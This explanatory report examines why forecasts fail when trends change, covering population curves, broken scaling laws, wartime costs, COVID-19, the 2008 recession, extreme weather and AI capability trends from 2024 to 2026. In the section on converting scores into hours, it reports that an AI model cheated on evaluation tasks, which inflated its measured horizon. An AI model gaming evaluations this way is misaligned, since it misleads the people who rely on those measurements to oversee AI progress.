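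A curve fitted to data that already show growth slowing can still predict the wrong ceiling. In the 1920s Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University fitted a logistic curve to the American population from 1790 to 1910. Nautilus describes the match as remarkably good. Their curve had a ceiling of about 200 million, so the 1910 population of 92 million was already nearly half of it, and growth really had slowed. The population passed 200 million in 1968 and kept growing. Pearl also estimated a ceiling of 2 billion for the world population, which exceeded that number by 1930.

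Pearl and Reed assumed that a fixed ceiling caused the slowdown in population growth, but later changes in births, deaths and immigration raised the population far above it. Their logistic curve and the hyperbola of von Foerster and colleagues both fitted population data closely, but the logistic failed because its limit was too low and the hyperbola because it had no limit.

### Breaks in neural scaling laws

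AI developers often train small models to predict how well a much larger and more expensive one will perform. They fit a neural scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the compute used to train it. A common measure of performance is loss, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. Loss has often followed a power law over a wide range of compute, so developers can extend the curve to larger models with some confidence.

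Users care more about downstream tasks, such as answering questions or solving puzzles, where performance is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier results for 46 tasks. Performance improved predictably as loss fell in 18 of them (39%). In the others, it jumped, got worse, moved erratically or showed no clear trend. Apparently minor changes to an experiment could also change the pattern, so a task that scaled predictably in one study might not in another.

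These results show that a smooth trend in loss is a poor guide to whether the ability someone wants to forecast will also change smoothly. The 61% failure rate may not hold for all tasks, because it comes from one set of experiments with fairly small models, and many of today's models are far larger.

Ethan Caballero and three colleagues had already proposed a more flexible curve in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, and leaving out a constant for the lowest possible error, the formula is

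error = b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

C is compute, and d is the amount of compute at which the slope changes. On logarithmic scales, the error first falls with slope −c₀ and later with slope −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f controls how gradual the change is. Each further bend adds another bracket and three more constants.

Caballero and colleagues found that this formula fitted many kinds of results, including sudden improvements that a single power law misses. But a forecaster has to estimate d from smaller models, and the data may contain almost no information about it. The table shows how far the error falls below the original power law when c₁ is 0.3.

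| Compute compared with the break | Sharp break (f = 0.2) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | less than 0.0001% | 3% |
| Half | 0.2% | 11% |
| Equal | 4% | 19% |
| Ten times | 50% | 51% |

If the break is sharp and the largest test model uses a tenth of the compute at which it occurs, the developer would have to measure error to better than one part in a million to detect the break in advance. Without that precision, the original power law and the broken one fit equally well, so a statistical test will favour the simpler one. Caballero and colleagues noted that their formula can predict what follows a sharp break only with data from close to the break or beyond it.

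A gradual break leaves a visible gap earlier, but the gap doesn't show where the break is. If the developer knew the original power law exactly and found that the error of the largest test model was 3% below it, the break would be at ten times that model's compute if f were 1, but at only about 1.1 times if f were 0.2. In practice the developer also has to estimate b and c₀ from the same few models, and a slightly steeper power law with no break may account for the 3%.

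## Whether mechanistic models forecast better after conditions change

When two curves fit the past equally well, a forecaster may be able to choose between them using knowledge of the causes. Such knowledge helped demographers forecast world population in the 1950s. Researchers have also studied both trend and mechanistic models in four fields where conditions changed more abruptly: military production in the Second World War, the COVID-19 epidemic, the recession of 2008 and record-breaking weather. Mechanistic models had a clear advantage only in the weather forecasts.

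### American factories at war

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production grows steadily, and the Second World War interrupted that growth. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production of many weapons later levelled off or fell. The armed forces ordered what they needed at the front, and a War Department review board appointed in 1943 noted that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Falling prices therefore did little to cause the surge.

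Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used these conditions to measure how much each law contributed to the fall in costs. Their main equation describes the change from one month to the next:

change in log cost = α + β × change in log cumulative production

The constant α is the change that comes with time, as in Moore's law, and the coefficient β is the effect of production experience, as in Wright's law. Both are negative when costs fall.

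Ford was building 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, roughly in line with cumulative production, though it should have risen again if cost depended on the current rate of production. Data on one product can't separate the effect of experience from that of time, because both kept increasing. Lafond and colleagues could separate them by pooling data on many products whose output rose and fell at different dates.

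| Data | Monthly fall in log cost | Share due to time | Cost reduction per doubling of production, ignoring time | Cost reduction per doubling, allowing for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.066 | 33% | 16% | 14% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.008 | 60% | 7% | 4% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.008 | 54% | 12% | 7% |

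Experience accounts for roughly the rest of the fall. The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the two contributions as "in roughly similar proportions".

If a model explains falling costs only by Wright's law, it attributes to production some improvements that would have happened anyway, so it exaggerates how much extra production would lower costs. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes the same problem with research spending. A curve that relates cost only to production also attributes the savings from research to production.

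If time and production each accounted for half of the past decline in cost, then in the earlier solar example, where production growth halves, cost would fall to 47% of its starting level after ten years. The forecast from Moore's law would be 37%, about 22% too low, and the forecast from Wright's law would be 61%, about 28% too high. Including production would therefore give a forecaster no advantage unless the model also allowed for time.

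These shares are uncertain. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate roughly how much manufacturers had produced before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share due to time to as much as 70%. When they allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. The effect also varied widely between products. Prices paid by the Quartermaster branch, which bought common goods such as clothing, rose during the war, and Lafond and colleagues left that branch out of the pooled estimate.

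The study doesn't identify what experience consists of. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier research on Liberty ships, a type of cargo ship. That research found that better equipment explained much of the improvement economists had attributed to learning. Lafond and colleagues estimated the shares from the complete wartime record and did not test any forecasts. Theodore Wright, who discovered the law, ran American aircraft production during the war and reputedly used it to forecast costs, but the study doesn't examine how accurate his forecasts were.

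### Deaths from COVID-19

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of American deaths from COVID-19. Its first model fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths, so its forecast of daily deaths followed a symmetrical bell curve. The curve's expected shape came partly from Wuhan, where a strict lockdown had ended the first wave. The model did not represent how people infect one another.

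Mechanistic epidemic models usually divide the population into groups, such as people who can catch the disease, people who are infectious and people who have recovered. In the simplest version, infections grow at the rate

growth rate = (R − 1) / D

where R is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious.

The two methods can give very different forecasts after a peak. With a bell curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount every day. If deaths grow by 20% a day 20 days before the peak, they must fall by 20% a day 20 days after it and almost stop by 40 days after it. In the mechanistic model, the decline depends on R. If social distancing reduces R to 0.9 and people are infectious for five days, infections fall by only 2% a day. After 40 days, they are still at 45% of their peak.

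American Covid-19 deaths declined slowly. In April, IHME's central forecast was about 60,000 deaths by early August, but the country passed that number before the end of April and had more than 150,000 by early August. In *Caution Warranted* (2020), the epidemiologists Nicholas Jewell, Joseph Lewnard and Britta Jewell criticised the model for having no basis in how the disease spreads. In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Marchant and colleagues checked the model's next-day forecasts for each state and found that actual deaths fell outside its 95% range as much as 70% of the time. In early May, IHME combined its curve with a mechanistic model, and the central forecast for early August rose to about 134,000.

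Mechanistic models were hard to score early in the COVID-19 pandemic because many of their best-known results were scenarios. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London calculated that about 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody changed their behaviour. People did change their behaviour, so the actual death toll couldn't show whether the calculation was right.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub allowed a fairer comparison by collecting forecasts from many teams every week, before anyone knew the outcome. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths. About two-thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline that carried the latest weekly figure forward. The most consistently accurate forecasts came from an ensemble of dozens of teams' forecasts.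 The ensemble included both mechanistic and statistical models, so its accuracy doesn't show which type forecasts better.

*Real-time mechanistic Bayesian forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Gibson, Reich and Sheldon, 2023) describes a mechanistic model that came a close second to the ensemble among nine models whose teams submitted forecasts throughout the study period. The model used the standard equations for infection but kept re-estimating the transmission rate from new data. This re-estimation resembles the corrections that economists use after a break, so the model's success is evidence for adapting to change as well as for modelling causes.

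Every kind of model still had difficulty forecasting turning points. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams, made up to four weeks ahead. Most models beat the baseline overall, but they generally did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. As cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that should have contained 95% of them.

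Even a model with the correct mechanism forecasts badly if it is given the wrong R. Suppose a forecaster expects R to stay at 0.9, but a new variant raises it to 1.3. Under the growth formula, infections then grow by 6% a day instead of falling by 2%, and after four weeks they are about nine times the forecast. Deaths are easier to forecast a few weeks ahead, because most people who will die in that time are already infected, and many have already tested positive.

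The Forecast Hub did not run a controlled comparison of the two methods. Its teams differed in data and skill, so the ranking of their models is weak evidence about the methods.

### The recession of 2008

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which calculate the path of an economy from the decisions of households, firms and a central bank. The modeled households and firms plan ahead and respond to policy, a feature meant to address the Lucas critique.

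*How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) tested a widely used model of this type on American data. It compared the model with the judgement of the Federal Reserve's staff and with a statistical model that used the same seven data series but hardly any economic theory. Edge and Gürkaynak re-estimated both models for each forecast date, using only the figures available at the time, to make the hindcast fair.

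For forecasts made from 1992 to 2004, the DSGE model usually had the smallest errors of the three methods, but all three forecast poorly. Beyond the current quarter, none accounted for more than 9% of the variation in inflation or economic growth. Always forecasting the average over the whole period did about as well, though this comparison slightly favors the constant forecast because nobody could have known that average in advance.

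Edge and Gürkaynak don't conclude that the model is wrong. If a central bank prevents the high inflation it expects by raising interest rates, only unexpected shocks will move inflation away from its target. Correct and incorrect models alike would then have little left to forecast, so a stable period can't show which model will do better when conditions change.

The recession that began in December 2007 was a harder test. The DSGE model's year-ahead forecasts were close to those of the Blue Chip consensus, the average forecast of about 50 banks and other companies. All the methods missed the recession and then underestimated its depth. As each quarter approached, the Blue Chip forecasters did better because they could follow the news and monthly figures. The DSGE model had no financial sector, so a banking crisis could not affect it directly. It also had no lower limit on interest rates,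 and it forecast that they would fall far below zero.

Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012), in *DSGE Model Based Forecasting*, examined how much adding a financial sector would have helped. They extended a similar model to include financial frictions, which make financially weak borrowers pay more for credit and cut their investment. They also gave the model data on the credit spread, which is how much more interest companies with a middling credit rating pay than the government does. The spread widens when lenders become worried.

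The next table shows what each version would have forecast on 10 January 2009 for growth in the last quarter of 2008. That quarter had already ended, but the government had not yet published its growth figures.

| Forecast | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +0.5% |
| Model with financial frictions | 0% |
| Model with financial frictions and the latest interest rates and credit spreads | about −1.3% |
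| Blue Chip consensus | about −1.3% |
| Actual growth | about −1.7% |

The standard model's forecast was 2.2 percentage points too high. Adding financial frictions and earlier credit data to the model reduced this error by 0.5 points, and adding the latest financial data reduced it by another 1.3. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in mid-September, too late to affect the third quarter's average credit spread much, so without the fourth-quarter figures the improved model had little information about the crisis. Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide emphasise that a model's success depended heavily on the information its users gave it.

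The added mechanism still mattered, because the standard model had no equation linking the credit spread to investment. But its forecast mostly reflected a collapse that had already happened. In October 2007, the versions with financial frictions gave more pessimistic forecasts than the Blue Chip forecasters, but they did not predict the collapse a year later. Actual growth in the last quarter of 2008 fell outside their 90% ranges.

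Researchers also knew by 2012 that financial frictions were the missing cause that had mattered. Theories of these frictions existed before the crisis, but a forecaster in 2006 could have added many other things to a model, such as oil prices or trade. The model without financial frictions was more accurate on average over the whole test period, and less accurate only during the crisis. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, found the same pattern for 1992 to 2011. They combined the two models with weights that changed over time, so that forecasters would not have to choose one permanently.

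Liberty Street Economics (2018), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoided the problem of hindsight by comparing DSGE forecasts that the bank had produced during the slow recovery after the recession with the Blue Chip consensus. The errors for economic growth were about the same size up to eight quarters ahead. Each DSGE forecast was made before the Blue Chip forecast it was compared with, so the model had slightly less information. The result shows that a mechanistic model could match experienced forecasters, but not that it could beat them.

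### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters can compare mechanistic models with models that learn only from past data, using millions of outcomes. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move. Newer AI models learn from decades of weather records how one state of the atmosphere usually leads to the next. They are much more complex than a trend line, but like one, they rely on patterns in past data and contain no physical laws.

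In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and a Shanghai team's Fuxi, were trained mainly on data from 1979 to 2017. In each of about 244,000 cells covering the world's land except Antarctica, the researchers looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that were outside the range for that cell and calendar month in the earlier data.

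They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Heat records were about five times as common as cold ones, the kind of imbalance a warming climate produces.

For all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The results for 2018 were similar.

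The AI models generally forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also tended to underestimate the largest heat and wind records, but by much less.

This weakness did not show up in the average score because heat records are rare. The researchers scored temperatures at two times of day for each cell, about 179 million over the year. Fewer than one in a thousand was a heat record, so a model could do badly on every record and still have the best average.

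Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred can also mislead, because a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would look excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one followed, and HRES was again more accurate. HRES also produced fewer false alarms than the AI models for the same share of records correctly forecast.

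These results may not apply to the newest AI models. The three models in the study each give a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimise the average squared error, which pulls forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. If 34 and 40 degrees are equally likely, the best single forecast by that measure is 37. Some of the underestimation could therefore come from this training, even if the models had learned the weather patterns correctly. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher not involved in the study, calls the three models an older generation and notes that newer ones produce a range of possible outcomes. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the team is now testing these newer models and suspects that they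 have similar limits.

A weather model with no built-in physics can sometimes forecast an event that is new to a region. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast correctly forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, possibly because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. They did not test rainfall forecasts themselves.

### When knowing the causes helped

Three conditions help explain these results. The model must include the cause that changed, the laws linking that cause to the outcome must be known and stable, and forecasters must be able to measure or predict the model's inputs.

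| Field | Relevant cause in the model | Laws known and stable | Inputs measured or predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| War production | Partly: experience, but not research | No: the effect varied widely between products | Production was on record, but orders kept changing |
| COVID-19 | Yes, in models of infection | For infection, but not for people's behaviour | For deaths a few weeks ahead, but not for new variants or changes in contacts |
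| Recession of 2008 | Only after researchers added financial frictions | Partly | Financial data were available at once, but nobody predicted the crisis |
| Extreme weather | Yes | Yes | Yes, for several days ahead |

Mechanistic models had the clearest advantage in weather forecasting, which meets all three conditions. Four cases are too few to prove that all three conditions are necessary, especially since the table describes them with hindsight. The comparisons within each field are better evidence. In the recession, the same model became far more accurate when it received the latest financial data. In the epidemic, infection models could use recent cases to forecast deaths, but they had no similar early signal for the next wave of cases.

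Technology forecasters usually meet the first condition only in part. Wright's law includes production but leaves out research, improvements borrowed from other industries and changes in material prices. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* suggests modelling production and research separately when they grow at different rates. This would help if a government cut its research budget while factories kept expanding. But the forecaster would then have to estimate two effects instead of one, and these are hard to separate because production and research grew together in most past data.

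Mechanistic models seldom meet the second condition. Physical laws can determine the minimum energy a process needs, but no comparable law determines how much cheaper a product becomes when a company makes twice as many. In the wartime data, doubling cumulative production cut labour per unit by about 14% in one set of products and total cost by about 4% in another. A forecaster who used the first figure for a product that followed the second would expect four doublings to cut its cost by 45%, but it would actually fall by about 14%.

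How well a forecaster can know a mechanistic model's inputs in advance depends on who controls production. A government that signs contracts for a fixed number of ships or vaccines knows one of the model's main inputs for the next few years, provided it doesn't change its orders. A company forecasting the price of batteries in 2040 has to predict how many batteries the whole world will buy, which will itself depend on the price.

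## Whether the trend in AI capabilities changed between 2024 and 2026

Forecasters can look for a regime change in AI while it may still be happening. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months. By late 2026, progress appeared faster on several measures, but the tests had also changed, and the newest evidence came mostly from one company, which kept much of it secret.

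### Three doubling times from one series

In January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time from three different starting years. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a measured time horizon of 320 minutes. The table shows the time horizon each estimate implies for a model released one year later.

| First year of the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
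| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

After a year the highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest, but over shorter periods the forecasts are hard to tell apart. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the three rates implied horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. The fastest rate best fits METR's estimate of 12 hours, but the estimate's interval included all three.

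If the trend had been steady since 2019, the three doubling times would differ only by chance. They differ by more than a factor of two, but part of the gap comes from where the last fit begins. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, from February 2019, and 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, which is a doubling every 7 months. Claude 3 Opus, released a year after GPT-4, also had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The horizon then grew 80-fold by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 3.3 months if measured from Claude 3 Opus but every 5.1 months if measured from GPT-4.

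A fit that starts in 2024 therefore begins at the end of a flat year. If progress paused and then caught up, the fit overstates the new trend. If the year only looks flat because of which models METR tested, the fit may still be too steep, because it starts from an unusually low point. Either way, the doubling time since GPT-4 is shorter than seven months, so the starting year affects the estimated size of the acceleration more than whether there was one.

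### How scores become hours

METR's scale has to cover models that could barely write a paragraph and models that can write complex programs. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, no single test was both easy enough for the weaker models and hard enough for the stronger ones, so METR combined three. One contains 66 small steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

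For each AI model, METR then fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/s).

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%. In March, METR corrected its statistical modelling and revised the estimates to 12 hours and 70 minutes. The correction alone lowered the 50% horizon by 17% and raised the 80% horizon by 11%. The new figures imply that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer, with the slope s at about 0.60 instead of 0.53. Corrections like this affect the newest models most, because few tasks are long enough to show where their success rate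 drops to 50%.

The correction is too small to explain the faster trend. A 17% cut removes about a quarter of a doubling, and the horizon doubled more than six times between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the tasks affected the trend more. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, raising the measured growth rate by almost a quarter. But 109 days is still much shorter than seven months, so the acceleration also appears on the old tasks.

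By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure AI agents' horizons. Cotra, who works there, doubted that colleagues could build enough new software tasks of a similar kind to keep measuring through the end of the year. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, researchers can tell only that its horizon is long, so they could miss a break in the trend, including a slowdown.

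Cheating creates another difficulty. In June 2026 METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 24 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the attempts with cheating are excluded.

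| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon, with s = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 12 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 24 hours |
| Count them as successes | 60% | 47 hours |

The highest value is almost four times the lowest, a difference of nearly two doublings. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the scoring rule affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

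METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added longer tasks, but its title still describes AI capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

### Other measures of the same years

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in its own index, the ECI. It fitted two straight lines to the best score over time, using data up to December 2025, and the best fit changed slope in April 2024. The score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it.

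These figures agree well with METR's. By the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 8 points a year means a doubling every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year means one every 4 months. The two organisations tested many of the same models, however, which makes the agreement weaker confirmation. If a few developers had trained their models unusually hard for coding and mathematics tests in 2024, that could have made both measures rise faster.

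Epoch AI also searched for the break date that best fit the data, so its result proves little without the stricter statistical test that such a search requires. A gradual acceleration can look like a sharp break in April 2024 if an analyst fits only straight lines.

A separate series shows no obvious bend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from a different set of machine-learning problems and finds that a single curve fits them very well from June 2023 to February 2026. But the series begins less than a year before Epoch AI's break, so it contains little of the old trend to compare with the new one. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also acknowledges that its figures for how long the tasks take people are language models' estimates, not timings of people doing them.

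The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of hacking tasks the models can complete. Late in 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. It then revised the doubling time more than once as newer models did better than the trend. A forecaster would expect repeated errors in one direction after a change in slope. However, hacking tasks, like software tasks, have a clear test of success, so this series can't show whether progress sped up on other kinds of work.

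### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The 2024 break concerns the best models from all companies. In November 2026, METR reported signs of a second break, at Anthropic, from October 2025 onwards. METR compared Anthropic's rate since then with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, a period mostly after the break that Epoch AI found. If both changes are real, the second added to the first.

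METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and saw data that outsiders rarely see, including scores of unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free for the work.

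METR's main result is a 1.9-fold rise in AECI growth since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold rise in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher estimate to the inclusion of newer models. The Indian Express lists three of these unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

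The confidence interval covers only how far the result might vary by chance if the method of analysis is right. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers reduced the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores more reliable. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts of AI as a whole, since 1.4 means about 17 months of past progress in a year and 1.9 means about 23.

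METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Before the project, it had thought a large acceleration unlikely. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, explains that returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast. Because the result went against METR's expectations, it is less likely to reflect what METR hoped to find.

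METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. thezvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence would also raise new doubts.

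Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports another criticism, that METR is a weaker check than a bank examiner because its access depends on the company's cooperation.

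Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a total above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a factor of 2 mattered to Anthropic's safety policy. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July.

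### One step up or a steeper line

Much of the dispute about Anthropic's trend concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a larger kind of model that Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that scores rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release from the older series of models, scored only about one point above the line.

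The change in AI capabilities looks more like a single jump than a general acceleration. If AI had already doubled the pace of all research at Anthropic, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. A larger model could produce a jump without researchers making progress any faster.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post with several redrawn versions of METR's chart, favours a mixture. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the published points quite well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use the model, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one.

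The table shows how far above the old trend line a new model should score under each of these explanations, assuming an old slope of 13.6 points a year and a jump six months after October 2025.

| Months after October 2025 | Jump only | Jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | No jump, 1.9 times the old slope from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| 18 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 18.4 |

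All three explanations fitted Mythos Preview about equally well when it appeared. The unreleased models were later evidence against a jump alone, but they barely help to choose between the other two explanations, which were still only about 2 points apart in October 2026. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models share their basic training with public models, yet they differ from those models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, almost as much as the gap between the two explanations. dprkay also thinks the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are large.

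By April 2027 the gap should be about 4 points. But if progress is still speeding up, neither straight line will be right. dprkay currently guesses that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached double.

### What could have caused it

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate and the effects of the causes are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes account for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

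The estimate refers to October 2026. METR thought that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A forecaster who assumes that AI caused the break from the start would attribute the early part of it to the wrong cause.

Staff reports give some idea of AI's contribution but are hard to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no".

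The amount of code is easier to count. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that AI coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. For example, if coding and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI models may write longer code than people do for the same task. Even a researcher who produces twice as much still has to wait for experiments to run.

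Compute is the most obvious alternative cause. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made an unusually large one-off increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which could mean it was about five times as large. METR later rejected faster scaling of training compute as the cause, though dprkay notes that METR's statement may apply only to the change in slope and not to a jump.

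Anthropic may also have been catching up. Todd observed that its models had lagged on the ECI before Mythos. A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, so it can improve quickly until it reaches the front. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. But catching up can't explain progress after Anthropic had reached the front, so the unreleased models from the autumn of 2026 are the most relevant evidence against this explanation.

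An unusually slow baseline would have a similar effect. METR's list of the main limitations of its estimate includes reasons why Anthropic's early growth might have been abnormally slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, the later rate would be only about 1.5 times normal.

Other inputs also grew. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much of it came from AI. Spending on AI agents is also partly such an input, so it is not always possible to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of paying for more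 of it.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. A company can catch up only once, whereas hiring can continue for longer, though experienced researchers are scarce. If AI is the cause, better models could speed up work on the next ones. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

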